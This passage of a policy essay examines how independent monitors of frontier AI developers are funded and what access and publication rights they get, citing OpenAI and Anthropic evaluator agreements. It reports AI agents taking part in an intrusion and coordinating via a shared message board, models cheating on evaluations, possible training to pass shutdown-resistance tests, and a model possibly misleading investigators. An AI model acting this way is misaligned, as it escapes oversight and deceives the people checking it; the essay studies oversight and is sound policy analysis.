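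There is some evidence about the separate effects. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. But the bonus began at every treated plant at the start of the second year, so anything else that changed then could have contributed. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might check those plants too.

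A planner who copies only the central pool therefore cannot assume that false reports will fall by 80%. The package is also harder to apply to AI monitoring than to pollution monitoring. A college can measure the same chimney again, but two competent researchers may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. A bonus for agreeing with the second researcher could lead the first to guess what the second will say. The package suits questions with checkable answers, such as whether a developer ran a promised test before a release.

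There are also few frontier developers and few qualified monitors, so there are fewer possible pairings to randomise. An embedded team needs months to learn how a company works, and constant reassignment would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in complex fields and suggested assignments longer than a year. They also noted that their study covered only two years, and warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

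The reform's total cost was tentatively estimated at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though the benefits estimate relies on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution causes.

### Monitors that live on donations

METR does not charge developers for its assessments. It assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement, as Tom's Guide reported. Its money comes mainly from philanthropy. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund ambitious non-profit work. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), about $17 million of a $38 million grant shared with the research organisation RAND would support METR's work. In August 2026, METR announced $71 million in commitments, more than four times its share of that grant.

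METR now names a wide range of supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from the UK government's AI Security Institute and a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. This variety helps METR stay independent, but its list of supporters doesn't include how much each one gave. If one donor supplied 60% of the budget, having 20 smaller donors would do little to reduce METR's dependence on that one.

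METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. This probably costs METR a lot of money, since some of these employees are both rich and worried about AI, but it is the right policy for an organisation that investigates their employers.

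Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop standards for audits rather than carry them out. It had raised $7.5 million by then, and accepted donations from non-executive employees of frontier developers. Its other donors included Coefficient Giving; Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws to license private verifiers; and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them.

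Fathom and the insurance company both want more auditing, so AVERI has little reason to fear them when it calls for audits. It might find it harder to conclude that licensed verifiers or insurers were doing a bad job. These ties matter less than they would at METR because AVERI doesn't inspect developers itself, but they are a reason to seek other opinions on the standards it writes.

A monitor can quickly become dependent on a single donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* records that Coefficient Giving gave the non-profit, which studies trends in AI, $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Few other donors could replace a grant of that size. Epoch AI has also had trouble with money from a developer. OpenAI paid for problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test of mathematical ability, but Epoch AI did not disclose this publicly until December 2024, and later admitted that it should have told the mathematicians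 who wrote the problems sooner.

### Accenture and the open letter

Anthropic pays for its first embedded monitor directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation, but this investment is not a fee paid by one to the other.

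According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justified paying Accenture directly by saying the work was important and urgent, and said that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The arrangement leaves Accenture free to work with other developers and Anthropic free to bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

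The companies' other business with each other is the larger problem. TechInformed's *Accenture Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30000 employee training program* reported that the joint business group Accenture and Anthropic formed in December 2025 would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture would also give tens of thousands of its developers Anthropic's programming tool. When Anthropic announced the group, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said the partnership would help clients move from experimenting with AI to reinventing their businesses with it. A damaging report on Anthropic from Faculty would make the partnership harder to sell to those clients.

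Suppose a consulting firm would lose $400 million of other business if someone exposed a dishonest report on a developer. If an honest report would lose the firm a $20 million evaluation contract, the chance of exposure has to exceed 5% to keep the firm honest. If an honest report would also lose it a joint sales business with the developer worth $180 million, the chance has to exceed 50%.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, evaluators published an open letter against such ties, signed by more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories asked for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". An evaluator should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies, those companies should not own or govern it, and no payment or other reward should depend on its findings. Accenture clearly fails the first condition.

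The value of a client has to be judged from the position of the people who write the report. Accenture would probably survive losing Anthropic's business, whereas a small non-profit might not survive losing access, but the fate of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen suggests that size alone does not make a firm willing to offend a client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. This was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was a great deal to the partners who handled the account.

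The letter's conditions would still allow a developer to pay a monitor a flat fee and then decide whether to renew the contract, which can reward leniency almost as well as a bonus. Bond issuers didn't need to pay rating agencies extra for a better rating, since they could take their business elsewhere.

### Goodfire

Goodfire's work at OpenAI raises a question about ownership as well as payment. Goodfire is a for-profit company, and one of its investors is OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which joined its $50 million funding round in April 2025. Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI is also hard to judge from outside. Mother Jones found its terms the vaguest of the four agreements, because they promised "deep access" without defining it.

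OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion creates a much larger incentive to avoid embarrassing OpenAI than any ordinary fee. Suppose a sale to OpenAI would bring Goodfire's shareholders $1 billion more than they could expect otherwise, and that publishing an embarrassing finding would cut the chance of a new offer from 10% to 5%. The finding would then cost them $50 million on average. According to Zvi, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale, so it might still sell later at a higher price. A monitor could remove most of the doubt about its independence by agreeing not to sell itself to a developer for, say, two years after assessing that developer.

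OpenAI's researchers need honest results from Goodfire to fix their models, so both sides have good reason to be frank in private. But the public needs another monitor to tell it whether the fixes worked.

### A levy and a neutral paymaster

Koivula and Tlaie propose a system similar to Gujarat's central pool. Developers would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie estimated in 2025 that each leading company would pay between $10 million and $50 million. If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would receive $150 million a year, about as much as METR would raise if it kept raising money at its recent rate.

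An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for assessors, give them a protected way to report interference, and move them to another company after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, could get the fund started.

Capital spending is a poor basis for the levy. Some developers rent much of their computing from other companies, so they could train large models while owning few data centres. A levy on all spending on AI development, including rented computing, would be harder to escape. It would also have to be compulsory, because a developer that can stop contributing after a harsh report keeps some of a client's power over the monitor.

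The fund's board would become the most valuable thing for a developer to capture, because a biased fund could affect every monitor at once, not just those supported by a single donor. Developers should therefore have no vote on which monitors receive money, and no monitor that depends on the fund should sit on its board. The Alaskan oil council is legally guaranteed funding but still has to negotiate the amount with the company it watches, so a law should fix the rate of the levy as well as the duty to pay it.

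Governments could pay for monitors out of general taxation instead. Monitors would then not depend on the developers, but a government may want its country's AI companies to grow quickly and dislike reports that slow them down. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies alone. A monitor that depended on annual federal grants might hesitate to contradict him. Grants that last longer than one government's term would reduce this risk, and money from several countries would reduce it further.

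### The case for compulsory insurance

Under several American proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the private organisations that certify their safety. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a financial incentive that may conflict with high standards. Verifiers might compete for developers' business by being lenient, although supporters of private verification expect competition to improve it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes such schemes, told CNBC that without government oversight verifiers could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour, and he wants the government to license them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that experts had a similar concern about the present voluntary arrangements, in which Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers.

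LawAI, a legal think tank, would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay if a model caused harm, so it would want to know how dangerous the model was before setting a price. It could hire its own inspectors, charge careless developers more, or refuse to cover them. It would have a reason to want accurate findings from its inspectors, because it would lose money if they missed a fault.

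Insurers have reduced danger before. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. Dattani and Kvist have a stake in the argument because they co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

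LawAI adds that an insurer can have more reason to prevent fires than a homeowner. Fireproofing one house protects the houses next to it, and an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of that benefit. An insurer that covered several frontier developers might likewise pay for safety research that each of them would rather leave to the others.

### Objections to insurers

An insurer cares about harm only up to the amount it might have to pay. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion of damage, and each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. An inspection that cut that chance by a quarter would save the insurer an average of $2.5 million a year and society $250 million. If the inspection costs $5 million a year, the insurer won't buy it. Insurers also wouldn't have to pay for some harms, because the victims couldn't prove what had caused them.

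Insurers may be unable to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they can't see how their customers use and govern AI, or whether the safety controls that customers describe exist. It points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that even then insurers could price risk but had no means to make customers reduce it. This objection is weaker for a handful of frontier developers, since an insurer could demand access before agreeing to cover them. But an insurer can't work out the odds of a rare disaster from half a dozen companies that haven't yet had one.

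Many insurers would rather not cover AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If the law required developers to hold insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban frontier development or force the state to provide the cover.

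Trout (2024) proposes that the state charge developers a compulsory fee for each training run, based mainly on its effective compute, a measure of how much computing power goes into a model. This would be simple to administer, but if the fee depended only on compute, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one for a run of the same size. Adjusting the fee for good safety work would require inspectors, who would also have to be paid.

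Catastrophe bonds could bring in other investors. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their money if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. Regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of their licence. Whoever decided whether an accident met the definition would come under pressure from investors to say that it didn't.

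Insurance is most promising for harms that happen fairly often and end in court, such as leaks of customer data. Relying on it for rare catastrophes would be unwise, since a lax insurer could collect premiums for 20 years before anybody discovered its mistake. Insurers also have little reason to publish what their inspectors find, so the public would need other monitors even if insurance worked well.

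### Combining the sources

A monitor can reduce its dependence by limiting how much any funder gives and how suddenly that funder can leave. Suppose it spends $20 million a year. If one donor provides $12 million through annual grants, that donor can force it to lay off most of its staff within a year by withdrawing. If five funders each provide $4 million a year and commit for three years at a time, the monitor loses only a fifth of its budget when one leaves, and has some warning. A reserve of $4 million would cover the gap for a year. This works only if the funders decide independently, because five foundations that follow the same adviser may all leave together.

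Different funders can also pay for different kinds of work. A compulsory levy suits routine inspections, because every developer needs them and a neutral body can assign them. Philanthropy should pay for second inspections and for investigations of the levy fund, since a monitor that depends on the fund would be reluctant to criticise it. Affected groups can pay for collecting their own members' complaints, provided somebody else decides whether they are sound.

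Until a levy exists, direct payment by developers may be the only way to build large embedded teams quickly. A developer that pays should commit the money for several years, give up the right to cancel because of a finding, and have no other significant business with the monitor. Anthropic could make its preference for pooled funding more convincing by announcing when it will stop paying Accenture directly.

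## Getting access and the right to publish

A developer that can't cut off a monitor's funding can still decide what the monitor sees and what it may publish. No law gives monitors a right of access, so they get it by signing an agreement with the developer, and the terms of that agreement largely determine what the public will learn.

Outsiders can rarely read these agreements. In November 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers, and one extract classed "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential. A tester bound by that term could not tell readers what limits it had worked under without OpenAI's consent.

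| Clause | Weak version | Strong version | What the weak version can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer picks the model, dates and questions | The monitor picks the questions and can follow a finding elsewhere | The same fault in another model or month |
| Systems and records | The developer selects files and hands them over | The monitor searches code, logs and training records itself | Anything missing from the selection |
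| Staff | Approved employees only | Any willing employee, in private | Doubts and disputes that nobody wrote down |
| Time on site | A few days, by invitation | A standing right to enter | Whatever takes longer to find or happens between visits |
| Confidentiality | Everything not already public, including the agreement | Listed secrets, for a fixed period | The limits on the monitor's work |
| Redaction | Any non-public fact, without notice | Listed grounds, with every cut marked | The evidence behind a conclusion |
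| Right of reply | Open-ended comments, including on tone | Corrections of fact by a fixed date, published with the report | How worried the monitor was |
| Publication | Only with the developer's approval | On a date the monitor chooses | The whole report |
| Termination | At any time, and the findings stay secret | Only for a stated breach, and the monitor may publish what it has | The finding that led to the termination |

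### Scope, systems and records

A developer and a monitor can sign an agreement and still disagree about its scope. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research would assess four claims, covering training, testing and use inside the company. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that within three weeks Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training".

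Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI first planned to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused.

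If Meinke is right, Apollo could learn whether that run rewarded subversion, but could learn very little about whether models had attempted subversion while working inside the company. The agreement could have prevented the dispute by listing the models, dates and records Apollo needed to test each claim. Any disagreement would then have emerged before the team moved in.

Apollo has much better access than testers had in 2024, when they mostly sent questions to a finished model. According to UA.News, it can see relevant training code and data, as well as the model's reasoning and rewards during reinforcement learning, and can question intermediate versions. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. That promise is hard to check, because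 an embarrassing training record may also be a trade secret.

Apollo's own standard is higher. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo wants all useful data, logs and documents, enough to do its job even if a developer were trying to hide something. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, gave a reason for wanting training data. A model may pass a test of whether it resists shutdown because its developer trained it to, and someone who sees only the finished model can't tell. A developer that won't open everything should at least give the monitor an index of all its records, so that the monitor knows what it is missing.

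### Staff and time on site

Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the authorised list.

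Apollo also agreed, in the terms that Zvi quotes, not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells the team that a manager switched off an alarm for a weekend because it kept interrupting a training run. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for that weekend's logs, if they fall within its scope. Without the logs, it can report only that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and readers won't know whether that was office gossip or a serious failure.

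OpenAI has a fair case for a rule like this, since an employee may be mistaken or bear a grudge. But the rule works worst for faults that left no record, which are the ones interviews are most useful for finding. A better version would let the monitor publish a statement that two employees had made separately, as long as it labelled the statement unconfirmed and printed the company's denial beside it.

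A monitor's freedom on site matters, as does the length of its visit. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to watch its AI agents. Both researchers had an escort and used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An escort protects secrets but also makes it difficult for a worried employee to speak to a monitor privately.

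### Three dismissals

Employees need to know that they can talk to a monitor without losing their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.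 Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that, according to their joint letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter covered, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, saying that the company generally keeps employment matters private.

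Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public evidence which account is right. Both could be partly true, if someone worried about safety told a monitor more than the rules allowed. Either way, the dismissals will probably make other employees more guarded, because they don't know which remark to METR went too far. An access agreement should therefore state in writing what employees may tell the monitor, and the developer should promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

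### Confidentiality and redaction

OpenAI's 2025 contract extracts treated the output of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work a tester produced by using them. In one extract, the duty of secrecy lasted two years, except for trade secrets, which it covered for as long as they remained secret. If a tester had to wait two years to disclose a fault, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

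In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research worked under two different redaction rules at OpenAI. For the review of its monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the researchers could state in the report whether it had removed anything important. They disclosed, for instance, that OpenAI had cut some context about how the main model was trained and used.

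Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

The hardest cases are those in which the evidence is itself a trade secret. If a developer's reward system taught a model to deceive, the details of that system would be both central to the finding and valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full report to the board, the company's executives and sometimes regulators. These readers could act on the evidence, but the board may be no more willing to do so than the executives. The agreement could therefore name a neutral expert, cleared to read everything, to settle disputes over redactions.

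### Reply and publication

A developer should be able to correct errors before a report appears. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to do this without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. But reviewing a draft can easily give a company such influence. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the researchers made corrections after feedback from OpenAI, but they also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Such changes matter even when the facts stay the same, because far fewer people will read about a failed safeguard on page 40 than at the start of the report. Limiting the developer's comments to questions of fact, and publishing them, would remove most of this influence.

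A right of approval is more powerful because it lets the developer block a report entirely. METR (2026) began its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. Lawyers may be needed to protect secrets, but a communications team normally looks after a company's reputation.

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

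Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models work and established a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

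Anthropic's distinction is understandable, since a new evaluator is more likely to misread what it sees or reveal a secret by accident. But it also lets Anthropic decide when an evaluator can publish without approval, and a new firm has a strong reason to please Anthropic until then. A fixed probation, after which the approval requirement ends automatically, would protect Anthropic's secrets without giving it this power. OpenAI's position is better, provided that "confidential" is defined narrowly. Under the definition in its 2025 extracts, redaction could remove almost everything an embedded monitor had learned.

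### Ending an agreement

If the developer can end the agreement whenever it likes, it can make all the earlier clauses worthless. Suppose a monitor discovers in its third month that managers have been overruling the safety team. The developer could then end the visit, collect its devices and remind the monitor that everything on them is confidential. A stronger agreement requires the developer to name a breach before ending the visit, and lets the monitor publish what it has found so far, along with the fact that the developer ended the work early.

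A developer can also decline to invite the monitor back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. The evaluators' open letter also asks for protection from retaliation. Longer terms would help, because a monitor with two years left has less reason to worry about renewal than one with six weeks left.

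### Compared with an employee

Altman promised employee-like access in September, but Von Arx told NPR that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read its internal Slack messages, and that she thought only two could really talk to employees. In October METR said that testers of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, Mother Jones noted. In its agreement with METR, OpenAI instead promises undefined "agreed access" within one training run.

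Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left, and that none of his colleagues could explain why they had to after Altman's public commitment. Both men have a grievance against the company, but its published terms support their main point.

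OpenAI's reasons deserve some weight. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and that these were chosen because they matter most for the safety claims in question. Starting narrowly is also a sensible way to test security arrangements. OpenAI's case would be more convincing if it had said when, or after what evidence of good conduct, the assessors would get access to the rest.

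Employee-like access would still not be enough for a monitor, because employees normally can't publish what they read, and their employer can dismiss them. On publication, the November agreements improve on OpenAI's older contracts. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which a tester bound by the terms in the 2025 extract could not have done without permission. Transluce got weaker terms, since it can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

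### What six days allowed

The Hugging Face inquiry is the best-documented example of what monitors can do in a short time with a lot of data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the inquiry's terms in unusual detail.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on 29 July that the inquiry would answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, dates that OpenAI had chosen. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. This was worth asking, although the answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test. The terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and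 whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing about OpenAI's conduct from even an excellent report.

The original plan was for two days on site. During the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts on the third visit, chosen by a simpler and broader search. An inquiry that stopped after two days would have used little more than a fifth of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they eventually had. It would also have contained mistakes, because the investigators did not learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent.

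They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming. They relied on OpenAI's word for several important facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no evidence against it.

Fortunately, they had two overlapping records: the transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had left for one another. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them, and concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Monitors should ask for overlapping records in any access agreement, because they can use one record to find gaps in the other.

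Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take one person about six days to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. That was all the time the three investigators had on site, so they had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and the investigators valued it at about $400,000.

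This made the amount of computing the developer allowed as important as the number of days. Each new question could require another pass through all 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, one pass would have taken nearly three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last.

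The AI agents also made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check thoroughly. They tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol themselves, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

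Using another company's model would have reduced that risk, but would have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. An openly available model running on computers inside OpenAI would have avoided both problems, but would have been somewhat less capable. The investigators could also have given a sample of transcripts to two different models and read for themselves the passages where the models disagreed.

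Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI's openness. They also disclosed that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Their findings about the agents are probably sound, because they rest on two large records that agree, but it is less certain that they emphasised the right things.

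### Levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell a six-day inquiry from a deeper one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) for how much confidence an audit can support. An auditor working at the lower levels relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines all the relevant systems, procedures and risks.

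AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and is the recommended starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything significant.

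OpenAI's November assessments probably fall between the first two levels. They drew on more internal material than most earlier tests, but none was as broad as AAL-2 requires, and Apollo's attestation rule means that part of its evidence depends on OpenAI's word.

A single grade can also mislead, because one report may mix strong evidence with weak. In the Hugging Face report, the finding that agents used a shared message board comes directly from the records, while the statement that OpenAI erased an earlier board's messages relies on the company's attestation. A monitor could label each finding according to whether it saw the evidence itself, checked a sample or took the developer's word. This would take almost no extra work and would show readers which findings depend on trust.

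### Monitoring without permission

Outside monitors avoid most of these restrictions because they sign no agreements, but they see much less. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, tests how often models cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control. It has also developed tests jointly with Nvidia, but still ranked an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions.

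Monitors can use product tests to compare companies that would never agree to the same inspection, but these tests can't show how a model behaves inside the company before release, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

Testers may also break a developer's terms of service, and the developer can close their accounts or sue. In 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a call by AI researchers for developers to promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). OpenAI widened its existing protection after seeing an early draft. But when The New York Times sued it over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Affected groups that test products are more likely than academics to end up in court, so they need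 these protections most.

Company disclosures are another source. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores AI companies on openness, gave OpenAI a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can keep it out. The point was for disclosure and did not depend on how the crawler behaved, but a publisher that knows the crawler's name can check its own server logs to see whether it stayed out.

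Monitors can learn more from lawsuits and share offerings, because a court can order a company to produce documents, and a company selling shares to the public has to describe its main risks. The 80 incidents alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI are unproven, but a monitor can use them to decide what to ask about next.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no document records, but they take a great risk in doing so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to officials or to people with authority inside the company. It doesn't clearly protect an employee who tells a private monitor. A monitor that receives such a report should explain this before the employee discloses more, and should look for evidence that would let it publish the finding without exposing its source.

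### Monitors that could use the secrets

Developers worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make evaluations harder to staff, since there are few qualified monitors, and would prevent a team from comparing two companies and noticing when one is unusually careless. It would be better to apply the ban to individuals than to whole organisations, so that METR, for example, could send different people to OpenAI and Anthropic.

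The worry is more justified when a monitor has a stake. A publisher suing OpenAI could find evidence in the training records that it would otherwise have to request through a court, and a rival developer could find methods worth copying. Even an honest inspector will remember what she read when she returns to her usual job.

Courts handle a version of this problem in disputes between competitors, where a judge may let outside lawyers and experts read a company's secrets on condition that they don't show them to their own client. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise information too sensitive to share directly, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry.

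Access could come in four tiers:

| What the monitor sees | Who could have it |
|---|---|
| Released products, with protection for good-faith testing | Anyone, including litigants and rivals |
| Answers to its questions, from searches that a neutral team runs | Affected groups, including those in a lawsuit |
| Logs, safety documents and staff, using the developer's devices | Monitors with no lawsuit, licence deal or competing product |
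| Model internals and training methods | A few named specialists who accept a waiting period before joining a rival |

Monitors can't answer some questions with only the lower tiers of access. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, argued in a comment quoted by NTIA, a US government agency, that auditors need to simulate what an attacker could do after stealing a model. This requires access to the model itself, which a litigant or rival shouldn't have.

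The second tier would suit many affected groups. Suppose a publishers' association wants to know how much of its members' work a developer has used. It gives a neutral team 10,000 passages, and the team searches the training data and reports how many it finds. The publishers never see the data. They get the result at the same time as the public, so they can't offer to keep it secret in exchange for a licence fee.

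The publishers would still have to trust the team's search, but they could test it. Among the 10,000 passages they could hide 100 that they already knew were in the training data, perhaps from documents released in an earlier lawsuit. If the team reported only 60 of those, its search would be missing about two in five, and the publishers could demand a better one without reading the developer's records.

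## Licensing monitors and giving their findings force

Developers currently decide how much access each monitor gets. Licensing moves that decision to a public authority, which sets conditions, admits the monitors that meet them and removes those that stop meeting them. The authority can also attach consequences to a monitor's findings, which a private organisation can't do alone.

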